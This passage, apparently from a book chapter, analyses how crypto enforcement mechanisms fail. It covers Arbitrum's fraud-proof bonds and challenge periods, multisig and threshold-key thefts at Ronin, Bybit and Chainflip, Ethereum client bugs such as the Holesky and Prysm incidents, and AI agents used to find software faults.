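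BoLD ties each claim to a history rather than to a person. Since only one history is correct, every honest participant defends the same claim, and a single correct defence counters any number of false claims in parallel. If one defender goes offline mid-dispute, another can make the next move without contacting the first. A dispute delays withdrawals by at most two challenge periods, which is 12.8 days, or 14 in Arbitrum's rounded figures. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* describes a rival design that works with smaller bonds but takes two to five challenge periods.

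An attacker who forfeits a bond can still delay withdrawals by an extra week. Arbitrum took the cost of that delay into account when it set the size of the bond. In October 2024 its bridge to Ethereum held about $3.4 billion. If all the owners had wanted to withdraw, a week's delay would have cost them $3.27 million, at 5 per cent a year. The 3,600 ETH bond was then worth around $9 million. The smaller bonds in later rounds make the attacker spend more than the defenders, 6.46 times as much in one place in Arbitrum's documents and 10 times in another. Making the attacker spend 1,000 times as much as the defenders would have required a bond of a million ETH.

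The bond is big enough to deter a delay, but far too small to deter theft. If an attacker has even a 1 in 370 chance of getting a false claim through unchallenged, the expected gain from the theft exceeds the expected loss of the bond. To protect the $3.4 billion, Arbitrum therefore depends almost entirely on somebody challenging a false claim in time. A successful challenge cancels the claim before any money is paid out, whereas slashing only takes a bond after the offence.

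### One honest challenger

Alvarez and colleagues assume that Ethereum keeps running and that at least one honest party takes part. The second assumption is much weaker than Ethereum's own requirement that honest validators hold two thirds of the stake. But *Looking for Attention* (2025) stresses that the honest party must also be watching, motivated and ready to act.

If nobody ever cheats, checking results costs money and finds nothing, so each validator would rather leave it to the others. Once they all do, cheating becomes profitable. Arbitrum acknowledges this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, and cites research that found no stable outcome in which everyone reliably checks without a reward for doing so.

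Giving challengers all of the forfeited bonds would reward them for checking claims, but it would also let an attacker post a false claim, challenge it and recover its own bond, delaying everybody's withdrawals for almost nothing. According to the *BoLD FAQ*, Arbitrum therefore pays challengers 1 per cent of the forfeited bonds and sends the rest to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, which governs the rollup. The main incentive to check claims has to come from the risk of loss to people with money on Arbitrum.

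Arbitrum's nodes check results by default, but an ordinary node that finds a false claim only raises an alarm. A challenger must also post bonds, which total 4,234 ETH (about $11 million at October 2026 prices) if the dispute goes all the way down to a single instruction. Any defender can set up a pool to raise the money, and contributors get it back if they win, but they have to find each other and pay in before the challenge period ends.

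### Optimism switches off its own proofs

Optimism opened its fault proofs to everyone in June 2024. The Optimism Foundation suspended them two months later because audits had found bugs in the dispute system, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024). No attacker had exploited the bugs. The Foundation used a power built into the design to fall back on a single trusted proposer, run by the developer OP Labs.

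In *Upgrade Proposal #10*, OP Labs engineer Mofi lists the flaws. One let an attacker defeat a true claim by submitting a record that ran one block too long. Another might have let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the simulated machine that settles disputes, although Mofi considered this infeasible in practice. A delegate replying to the proposal objected that the auditors had rated that bug critical, while OP Labs listed it only as high.

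The suspension disabled the enforcer but did not release the money. Pending withdrawals became invalid and their owners had to start again, so a withdrawal begun six days before the repair would take thirteen days in total. This delayed honest users, but it also meant that a thief would have gained nothing by trying to withdraw during the suspension.

Optimism deployed the fixes in September 2024 and reopened the proofs to everyone. It kept the emergency switch, and the fixes also let the switch's holders reset the starting point for new disputes. OP Labs did not commission another audit of the fixes, reasoning that the fallback would make it easy to recover from any remaining bug. One participant objected that fixes to faulty code were exactly what needed an audit. Another warned that if the system often ends up in its fallback, its safety depends mostly on the officials who hold the switch.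 An attacker may then find it easier to capture those officials than to win a dispute.

### Silence for a week

An optimistic rollup accepts a claim by default if nobody challenges it. An attacker can therefore get a false claim accepted by preventing challenges for 6.4 days, either by disabling the challengers or by keeping their transactions out of Ethereum's blocks. Arbitrum's Security Council might still intervene with its emergency powers, but the fault proof would have failed.

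Suppose twenty challengers on Arbitrum have the money and software to act, and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of silencing each one, independently of the others. The chance of silencing all twenty is about one in a million, far too low to make the theft worthwhile. If the chance of silencing each challenger rises to 90 per cent, the chance of silencing them all rises to 12 per cent, and the attacker would steal over $400 million on average. Arbitrum would need nearly sixty independent challengers to make the theft not worthwhile for an attacker that good.

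Blocking the transactions instead means bribing the proposers of Ethereum's blocks, and Berger and colleagues work out the price. Let T be the number of blocks in the window, N the number of moves the defender must get into them, D the defender's budget and A the attacker's. In each block the defender offers a fee for inclusion and the attacker, having seen the offer, may match it to keep the move out. The attacker can be sure of winning exactly when

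(T − N + 1)/N × D ≤ A.

The defender's best plan is to offer D/N every time. It has to pay only N times, while the attacker must match the offer in all but N − 1 of the blocks. Assuming 70 moves, the formula gives these figures:

| Window | Attacker's cost per $1 of defence | Defence budget that makes stealing $3.4 billion unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $102 | $33 million |
| 3 days | $308 | $11 million |
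| 6.4 days | $657 | $5.2 million |

The model puts the defender at a disadvantage by assuming that the attacker sees every offer first. It also leaves out the roughly 2 per cent of block proposers who use Ethereum's default software, which ranks transactions by fee. To exclude a move from one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the rest of the block with higher-fee transactions, which can cost many times the defender's offer.

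Challenge periods give weaker protection on a rollup that settles on Arbitrum instead of directly on Ethereum. Arbitrum's sequencer, the machine that orders its transactions, can hold back each move in a dispute for 24 hours before the sender may bypass it, so a dispute of 50 moves could be delayed by 50 days. Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, has added a buffer that shortens the 24-hour wait once the sequencer has used up a set allowance of delay, typically after about two days.

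### Whether a week is too long

A shorter window would save users money, since every withdrawal has to wait for it to end even when nobody cheats. Berger and colleagues, most of whom work at Offchain Labs, argue that it should be as short as safety permits. On the figures above, the risk of bribery alone hardly justifies a week-long window. People with $3.4 billion at risk could plausibly raise $11 million to defend it, which would be enough for a three-day window.

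One argument against shortening Arbitrum's challenge period from a week to three days is that the week was meant to protect against an attacker with more than half of Ethereum's stake, who can censor challenges without bribing anyone. Only a fork can stop such an attacker, and the period is a week because of a belief, which Arbitrum traces to Buterin, that users would organise a fork within seven days. With a three-day period, a false claim could be accepted and the money withdrawn before users had agreed on what to do.

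Even seven days may be too few. In the only precedent, Ethereum's users took more than a month to fork against The DAO's thief. They might move faster if the whole network were under attack, but they have never faced that situation.

Validity rollups require a mathematical proof for each result, instead of accepting results that nobody challenges. Ethereum rejects any result without a proof, so an attacker who silences everybody can halt withdrawals but cannot push through a false claim. These rollups therefore need no challenge period, but an attacker who could forge proofs would not have to wait a week to withdraw.

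## Splitting control among several key holders: the Ronin and Bybit thefts

If one key were enough to use the emergency powers that can override a challenge period, an attacker who stole it could use them too. Designers usually guard such powers with k-of-n control, which requires approval from at least k of n key holders and can also protect a bond. If the exchange puts the trader's $1.5 million under 5-of-9 control, a thief who steals one key can't transfer the money, and the exchange can still collect it after four holders have lost their keys.

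### Counting signatures or sharing a key

One form of k-of-n control is a multisignature (multisig) contract, a smart contract that stores n public keys and the number k. A holder proposes a transaction, others sign it, and someone submits the signatures to the contract. The contract carries out the transaction if at least k different holders have signed.

A threshold signature instead uses cryptography to enforce the required number of signers. Each holder has a share of the private key that matches a single public key, and any k holders can jointly produce one ordinary signature. On the blockchain, it looks the same as one person's signature, so the method works even on chains without smart contracts. The drawback is that, unlike a multisig contract, a threshold signature usually leaves no record of which holders signed, even if they conspired to hand the bond back to the trader.

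### Shamir's scheme

In 1979, Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the time lock, published the standard way of making shares. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial with k coefficients.

Suppose the private key is 6, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 4 and 1, and forms the polynomial

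f(x) = 6 + 4x + x².

Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. For example, f(2) = 18 becomes 1.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 11 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The key is f(0). For holders 1, 2 and 3, the formula for finding it from their shares is

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 33 − 3 + 10 = 40,

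which leaves 6 after division by 17. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

Two holders together learn nothing about the key. Holders 1 and 2 can compute 33 − 3 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17, so they know the key is 13 plus holder 3's share. But that share could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different key, so all seventeen keys remain equally likely. Ethereum's keys use a 78-digit prime instead of 17, which makes guessing the key infeasible.

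If the holders use the scheme only to store a key, they have to combine three shares on one computer to sign something. Malware on that computer can then steal the whole key.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signing removes that moment. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer picks a one-time random number r, derives a number e from the message and some public values, and publishes r + e × key. The key is a weighted sum of the shares, so each holder can compute part of the answer alone. Suppose e is 2, and holders 1, 2 and 3 pick the random numbers 5, 8 and 7:

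- Holder 1 publishes 5 + 2 × 3 × 11 = 71, which leaves 3.
- Holder 2 publishes 8 − 2 × 3 × 1 = 2.
- Holder 3 publishes 7 + 2 × 10 = 27, which leaves 10.

The three parts add up to 15. A single signer with the whole key and the combined random number (5 + 8 + 7 = 20, which leaves 3) would have published 3 + 2 × 6, which is also 15. Each random number hides its holder's share of the key, so whoever adds up the parts never sees the key. Real protocols add steps to stop a dishonest holder from picking a random number based on the others' choices. Ethereum accounts use a signature formula that involves a division, so the key holders have to exchange more messages.

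Nobody has to know the key at the start either. Each holder can pick a random polynomial, whose constant term is a secret number, and send every other holder a different point on it. Each holder then adds up the points received to get a share of the key. The key is the sum of the secret numbers, and no computer has ever held it.

### Stealing the bond and blocking its forfeiture

If moving the bond requires k of n key holders, a thief must control k of them, while a trader can prevent forfeiture by silencing n − k + 1, which leaves one fewer than required. Under 5-of-9 control, both numbers are five. Under 7-of-9 control, theft takes seven holders, but silencing three is enough to prevent forfeiture. Each increase of one in k raises the number needed for theft by one and lowers the number needed to block forfeiture by one.

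Blocking frees the trader only if the contract returns the bond by default. If the contract keeps the bond locked instead, an honest trader can permanently lose access to the money if three holders lose their keys.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each of the nine holders, independently of the others. The chance of compromising exactly five is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or 0.083 per cent, where 126 is the number of ways to choose five holders from nine. The chance of compromising at least five is 0.089 per cent.

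| Rule | Holders needed to steal | Chance | Holders needed to block | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5.3% |
| 8-of-9 | 8 | 0.000008% | 2 | 22.5% |

The table probably makes the higher thresholds look safer than they are, since silencing a holder is usually easier than obtaining a signature. If the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of silencing each holder, it has a 54 per cent chance of blocking a 7-of-9 group and a 10 per cent chance of blocking a 5-of-9 group.

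A multisig contract can ease this conflict by setting different thresholds for different actions. Suppose four of the nine holders can forfeit the bond, seven can release it early, and it otherwise returns to the trader at expiry. Blocking forfeiture then takes six holders, and theft takes seven. But four compromised holders can take an honest trader's bond. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least four are is about 0.8 per cent.

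### One cause that compromises everyone

All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a single event that compromises all nine, such as a break-in at a company they all rely on, the chance of theft under 5-of-9 control becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0009, or about 2.1 per cent, which is more than twenty times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event, so raising the threshold to seven only reduces the chance of theft to 2.0 per cent, while the chance of blocking rises from 2.1 to 7.2 per cent.

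Key holders often guard more than one bond, so even a 2 per cent chance of success can make an attack profitable. If the nine also hold the other traders' $20 million and are independent, an outsider who spends $50,000 on an attack can expect to steal only about $18,000. With the common cause, the expected haul is about $417,000.

### Ronin, March 2022

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their assets on Ethereum and paid them out when Ronin's validators approved a withdrawal. Nine validators had keys, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

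On 23 March 2022 an attacker used five signatures to take 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth one dollar) in two transactions. Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity’s Ronin Network* (2022) puts the loss at about $625 million. The FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. According to Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, the attacker tricked an employee with a targeted fake message, got into the company's network and from there gained access to all four. The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran its own validator. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis had asked the Axie DAO in November 2021 for help processing free transactions during a surge of users, and the Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its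 behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and three months later the attacker used it from inside Sky Mavis's systems.

Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine keys, so a thief who needed five had to defeat only Sky Mavis and any one of the other holders. The forgotten permission made defeating Sky Mavis alone enough, which left the bridge about as exposed as the one at Kelp DAO, a later victim that relied on a single verifier. Someone who checked only the bridge's rules would have missed this, because they required five of nine keys throughout.

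Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some nodes lagged behind the chain or got stuck, and a higher threshold risked delaying withdrawals. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. A threshold of six would also have stopped this attacker, but with eight, any two faulty nodes could halt the bridge.

The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user complained on 29 March that they could not withdraw 5,000 ETH. Sky Mavis admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

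Sky Mavis at first called the small number of validators the root cause, and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if different people run them. If Sky Mavis had run 45 of 100 validators with a threshold of 51, the same break-in would still have given the attacker 45 of the 51 signatures needed. Ronin's post-mortem also included a plan to require human approval for very large withdrawals. This dealt more directly with what had gone wrong, because somebody would have had to look at the transactions before the money left.

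### Bybit, February 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion to theft on or about 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency until October 2026, when the exchange Binance lost $6.3 billion, according to Poireault's *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (2026).

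Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, meaning one whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a multisig contract that needed three signatures, out of six according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). To prepare and sign transactions, Bybit's staff used a web page run by the wallet's provider, Safe. The theft went as follows:

1. The attackers compromised the laptop of a developer at Safe. They also hijacked the developer's cloud sessions, which got them past the second login check, according to Safe's findings in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).
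2. They altered the web page so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit.
3. When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the page sent a different transaction to the signer's device. It then restored the original details, so the next signer probably saw the routine transfer too.
4. The attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, which anyone may do. It moved no money, but it replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one of their own.
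5. Using the new program, they emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or about two and a half minutes.

The attackers obtained real signatures without stealing a key, and the contract counted them correctly. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in the contracts, and Bybit (2025) reported that its own investigators had found no break-in on its side. Each had a reputation to protect, but both accounts trace the attack to Safe's developer. The six holders had separate keys but relied on the same page to see what they were signing. Even a rule requiring all six signatures would probably have failed, because every holder would have seen the same false information.

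The signers had a second chance to catch the swap, since each key sat in a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what such screens would have shown. The genuine and false requests would both have appeared as long strings of code that differed only slightly. The most telling difference was that the false request used a type of operation that lets an outside program rewrite the wallet. But Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of that type in January, so even a signer who noticed the difference might have seen no reason to object.

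The Binance theft may have happened in a similar way. Binance's preliminary *Security Incident Update* says that an engineer's compromised laptop let an attacker submit withdrawals, and reports no sign of a leaked key.

### Chainflip, November 2026

Chainflip, a service for swapping assets between blockchains, used a threshold signature with far more key holders. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that 100 of its 150 validators had to take part in each signature, and that the network replaced the key every three days. If an attacker had an independent 10 per cent chance of compromising each validator, the chance of compromising the 100 needed would be less than 1 in 10⁶⁰.

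On 21 November 2026 an attacker emptied two of Chainflip's vaults of about $12.6 million. According to Chainflip's provisional *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker had registered as a validator with the minimum stake less than 20 hours before the first theft. The account never joined the active group, but the other validators accepted connections from any registered validator. The attacker apparently used those connections to exploit a flaw in a networking library that the validators' software shared, and copied the key shares from their machines.

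Threshold signing did prevent any machine in the network from ever holding the whole key, but the attacker collected enough key shares to sign without the network.

### Making the holders independent

Some of these weaknesses depend on who the holders are. If each of the nine works for a different organisation, one break-in cannot yield four signatures as it did at Sky Mavis. Spreading the holders across countries protects against a court or police force that could order several of them to sign or to refuse. Three refusals block a 7-of-9 group, so to keep any one government from blocking it, the exchange can have at most two holders per country and needs at least five countries. Blocking a 5-of-9 group takes five refusals, so three countries are enough.

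Spreading key holders across time zones can delay approvals. Suppose the nine holders approve each transaction by hand, live in evenly spaced time zones and are awake for 16 hours a day. Six are then awake at any moment. A 5-of-9 group can act at once, but a 7-of-9 group may have to wait up to 2 hours and 40 minutes for the next holder to wake up. The delay may be worse with a threshold signature, because the signers usually have to exchange messages in one session, and seven of these holders are never awake at the same time.

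Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers use computers reserved for signing, with little or no internet connection. It also recommends that each signer recalculate the transaction's digital fingerprint on a second machine and compare it, character by character, with the one on the hardware wallet's screen. The security company published this advice four days after the theft, when it still had to guess at some of Bybit's practices, but comparing the fingerprints would have exposed the altered page. The comparison adds some minutes of tedious work to each signature, and it only works if signers keep doing it after a hundred transactions have matched.

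Giving holders different display software also makes a higher threshold useful again. Suppose the 2 per cent risk comes from the web page that all nine holders use. The holders could instead be split into three groups of three, each using a different page with its own independent 2 per cent risk.

| Chance of theft | 5-of-9 | 7-of-9 |
|---|---|---|
| One page for all nine | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Three pages, three holders on each | 0.9% | 0.04% |

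The drawback is again that the group may be unable to sign, since losing any one page now stops three holders from signing. If a compromised page can also keep its users from signing, the chance of blocking a 7-of-9 group rises from 7.2 to 10.9 per cent.

Rivas and colleagues would also limit what the holders can sign. Bybit mostly needed to make transfers, but its wallet could run almost any operation, including the one that replaced its program. If the contract had allowed only transfers, the device could have displayed them in readable words. This approach suits bonds especially well because a bond contract needs just two instructions, one to forfeit the money and one to return it. It sacrifices flexibility rather than speed, since nobody can repair the contract later if it has a flaw.

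Share refresh limits how long a stolen share stays useful. The holders jointly create a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, and each adds a value from it to their share. If the polynomial is 2x + x², the shares in the earlier example change from 11, 1, 10, 4 and 0 to 14, 9, 8, 11 and 1. The key is still 6, because 3 × 14 − 3 × 9 + 8 = 23, which is 6 modulo 17. But a thief who combines holder 1's old share with the new shares of holders 2 and 3 gets 14. The thief therefore has to collect enough shares between two refreshes, provided that the holders delete the old ones. Every refresh takes time and requires holders to be online, and a holder who misses one has a useless share until the others help to restore it. Chainflip went further and replaced the entire key every three days, but the attacker acted before the next replacement.

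### Delaying the transfer

A time delay can help even after an attacker has enough signatures. The contract publishes the approved transaction but waits, say, two days before carrying it out, and a smaller group of key holders can cancel it during that time. With this delay at Bybit, the transaction that replaced the wallet's program would have been public for two days, and anyone who inspected it with other software could have warned the key holders.

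A two-day delay on withdrawals would not have stopped the Ronin theft if staff had still taken six days to notice it. At Chainflip, an automated monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft, but the team was still testing the monitor and had not connected it to the emergency alerts. A team member raised the alarm an hour after the theft, and new keys were active after an hour and 41 minutes. A two-hour delay would therefore have been just long enough, assuming the new keys could cancel pending withdrawals.

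Two hours is a long time for a swap service to keep customers waiting. An exchange that delays transfers out of its cold wallet has to keep more money in wallets that are always online and easier to steal from. But a bond rarely has to move quickly. Holding the trader's $1.5 million for two more days costs about $400 in interest at 5 per cent a year, and delaying a forfeiture does no harm as long as the bond stays locked.

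The people who can cancel a transaction become targets. If two of the nine key holders can cancel a release, a rival who gains control of those two can keep an honest trader's bond locked indefinitely. The exchange could limit them to three cancellations, but a thief who still controls enough keys could then succeed by submitting the same theft a fourth time.

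## When many enforcers fail together: software faults in Ethereum clients

Ethereum has far more validators than a bond has key holders, so an attacker would struggle to disable them one at a time. But most validators run one of a few programs, and a fault in a popular program can stop thousands at once. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts.

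### What the one-third bound leaves out

Proofs about distributed systems usually assume an honest majority, which limits how many members may misbehave. For systems like Ethereum, the limit is just under a third.

Suppose n members vote and up to f are faulty. The faulty ones may never answer, so the rest must be able to decide after hearing from n − f members. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. If everyone in the overlap were faulty, they could tell each group something different, and the groups would reach contradictory decisions. The overlap must therefore be larger than f, which means n > 3f. A system with 100 members can tolerate 33 faulty ones.

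The proof depends only on how many members are faulty, so an honest validator with a broken program counts the same as a bribed one. But a shared cause makes it much more likely that failures will exceed the limit, as they did with the nine key holders. If each of 100 validators has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that 34 or more fail is about 7 in 100 billion. If 40 of them run the same program, and it has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal fault, that chance is at least 1 per cent.

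### Do separately written programs fail separately?

An obvious remedy is to have several teams write the program independently. Engineers call this N-version programming, and in its usual form a system runs all N versions and accepts the majority's answer.

The best-known test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In it, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million more.

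Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so common teaching was not an obvious explanation. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistake. They had tested only one small problem, and cautioned that extra versions may still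 help, though less than the theory predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Among 48 programs written in three languages, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The main cause was one mistake about circles, which appeared across languages and in programs written by models from different companies.

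Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that used majority voting failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting can correct a mistake that only one program makes, but it doesn't help when two of the three make the same mistake.

### Ethereum's clients

A client is a program that a node runs to take part in Ethereum. A validator needs an execution client, which runs transactions and smart contracts, and a consensus client, which handles blocks and votes. Several teams write competing versions of each from a common specification, a practice called client diversity.

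If a client with less than a third of the stake crashes, its validators lose some rewards and the chain carries on. If the client has more than a third, finality stops, and if the fault lasts, the inactivity leak begins. A faulty client with more than two thirds can finalise a chain that breaks the rules.

That last case is also the most dangerous for the validators' bonds. Once the operators have repaired their software, they will want to vote for the correct chain, but that vote may contradict one they have already signed. With so many offenders at once, the correlation penalty would take their whole bonds, since a bug leaves the same evidence as a conspiracy.

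*Client diversity*, in Ethereum's documentation, gives client shares for October 2025, and Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* gives client shares among the nodes Ethernodes could find in June 2026.

| Client | Type | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | Execution | 41% | 40% |
| Nethermind | Execution | 38% | 27% |
| Besu | Execution | 16% | 12% |
| Reth | Execution | 2% | 15% |
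| Lighthouse | Consensus | 43% | 55% |
| Prysm | Consensus | 31% | 21% |
| Teku | Consensus | 14% | 9% |

The two columns may not be strictly comparable, and finality depends on stake, which a node count does not measure because one node may serve a single validator or thousands. Estimates of Lighthouse's share therefore vary. The staking service Lido reported that no consensus client served more than 33 per cent of Lido's validators at the end of 2025, while a reader's comment on *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* put Lighthouse at 69 per cent of usage at one large relay. A Lighthouse crash would probably stop finality, but it is uncertain whether the client runs anywhere near two thirds of the stake.

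Nodes can also share a hosting company. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Ethereum After the Merge*, published in July 2026, found that 64 per cent of nodes run in data centres and that three companies, Hetzner, Amazon Web Services and OVH, host about 40 per cent of nodes. If they also hosted about 40 per cent of stake, these three could stop finality by shutting down their Ethereum customers. But Four Pillars' *Is Ethereum really a world computer*, which counts validators, puts only 6.5 per cent of them at Hetzner and 5.1 per cent at OVH. The Cambridge project's research lead told The Block that nobody knows exactly how many validators run behind a given node.

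### Holesky, February 2025

Ethereum's developers try out upgrades on test networks, where ETH is worthless. On 24 February 2025 they activated the Pectra upgrade on one called Holesky, at 21:55 UTC according to ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*.

Each Ethereum network has its own address for the contract that receives validators' bonds. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for the Holesky test network. Those three accepted an invalid block, while EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that the other two, Erigon and Reth, rejected it. Three separate teams had made the same mistake, much as Knight and Leveson's students had.

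Validators with more than two thirds of the stake voted for the invalid block, and it became part of a justified checkpoint, one step short of being final. According to Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, an account from the company that develops Lighthouse, developers found the cause within an hour and soon released corrected software.

The network stayed broken because consensus clients follow the chain with the most votes, and once they have seen a justified checkpoint, they ignore blocks that do not descend from it. Lighthouse nodes with no fault in their own code could not return to the correct chain. Nodes also could not discard old data until the chain finalised, so Lighthouse's storage for recent data grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte. Many nodes ran out of memory and crashed. Lighthouse's developers had to add a setting that rejects a named block and a way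 for operators to connect to trusted nodes by hand.

Slashing protection, a record on the validator's own machine that stops it from signing contradictory votes, then hindered recovery. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025), a running log for operators, at first told them to leave the protection on because slashings were making the network less stable. On 28 February it told them to remove the protection and get their validators back online. Operators could risk being slashed because their bonds were worthless. On the main network, a third of the stake was worth nearly $40 billion in autumn 2026.

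Holesky finalised again on 10 March, two weeks after the upgrade. Two weeks is more than twice Arbitrum's 6.4-day challenge period. A similar failure on the main network could let a challenge period run out while nodes still disagreed about which chain contained the challenge.

### The Prysm fault, December 2025

On 4 December 2025, hours after Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade, nearly all nodes running the consensus client Prysm became overloaded. According to *Mainnet postmortems* by Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, these nodes were repeatedly recalculating old states of the chain to check votes from nodes that had fallen behind. The overloaded nodes could not respond to their validators in time, so the validators missed blocks and votes.

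The trouble began at about 02:45 UTC, and the first reports reached the Prysm team 45 minutes later. At 04:34 the team publicly told operators to switch on a setting already in the software. By 07:12 participation was back above 95 per cent. Over 42 epochs, about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards.

Participation fell as low as 75 per cent of the stake, but the chain kept finalising because this was still about eight percentage points above the required two thirds. Offchain Labs credits client diversity. If the same fault had struck a client with 40 per cent of the stake, participation would have dropped below two thirds and finality would have stopped. Even then, an outage of this length would not have saved the trader's bond from an eleven-day lock.

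The developers had run the faulty code on test networks for a month without seeing the problem, because it appears only on a large network where many validators have fallen behind. A similar fault had occurred in May 2023, when Ethereum briefly stopped finalising twice and Prysm overloaded itself by recalculating old states. Prysm ran on only about a third of the network at the time, yet participation fell to 31 per cent, partly because Teku had a similar weakness. Lighthouse stayed up by discarding the troublesome votes. Offchain Labs thinks that was the better choice in that incident, but says it would have caused trouble if the network had really split. The network therefore benefited from having clients that differed in design as well as authorship.

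An operator can also keep a second client in reserve. *Fusaka Fork Downtime* describes an operator whose Nethermind client kept rejecting a valid block during the same upgrade. Staff moved the validators to spare machines running Geth. This added 12 minutes of downtime, because the software first checked that no other machine was using the same keys. Ankr's validators were slashed for running the same keys on two machines, which this check is meant to prevent. Other operators use software that signs a vote only when several different clients agree on it.

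### Faults that AI found in 2026

These failures were accidents, but an attacker who found a software fault like these first could choose when to trigger it. In 2026, AI tools began finding such faults.

In February, Octane Security announced that its AI had found a serious fault in Nethermind. According to ForkLog's *AI Audit Uncovers Critical Bug in Ethereum Client*, the fault could have stopped local block production for 38 per cent of validators. The Ethereum Foundation paid its maximum reward of $50,000. Nethermind fixed the fault before anyone exploited it, as DL News also reported.

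Local production means a validator builds its own block instead of taking one from a specialist builder. The network would therefore probably have lost much less than 38 per cent of its blocks. Finality would probably have continued, since validators can vote without building blocks. The danger was greater if someone also attacked the builders or relays, because validators then fall back on building blocks themselves.

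The Foundation's own AI agents found a fault in gossipsub, the part of a networking library that consensus clients use to pass messages. OSV's *GHSA-xqmp-fxgv-xvq5* (2026), the public advisory for CVE-2026-34219, describes a flaw in the Rust version that let any connected peer crash a node remotely. An earlier repair had fixed a related flaw but missed this one. According to Unchained, a crashed validator would have stayed offline until its operator restarted it. Different clients can fail together because they share a library, which a list of clients does not show, as the operators of Chainflip's 150 validators discovered.

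The Foundation's security team runs many agents in parallel on one program, and the agents coordinate by recording their claims in a shared repository (Baxevanis, 2026, *The triage is the product*). Some agents turn the code into specific hypotheses, such as a property that must always hold and a way it might break. Others each take one hypothesis and try to build a demonstration of it. Further agents decide what to examine next, recheck the results and remove duplicates.

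A candidate counts as a finding only if its demonstration breaks the real software and works for someone who did not write it. Even then, it can be misleading, because some crashes happen only in a version built for testing and others depend on an internal value that no outsider could produce. An agent may also supply a formal proof of a statement that is true regardless of what the code does. The agents are also weak at finding faults that require a sequence of individually valid steps, which Baxevanis considers the most expensive kind.

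Most candidates turn out to be wrong, duplicates or out of scope. Baxevanis doesn't publish the team's rate, because it would reflect the program under test more than the method. In a separate Anthropic project that he cites, an agent produced roughly a thousand reports, and about 86 per cent of the top group selected by ranking and expert review proved valid. People still make the final decisions at the Foundation, and Baxevanis thinks the bottleneck has moved from finding faults to judging the findings.

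### Does AI search help the defenders or the attackers?

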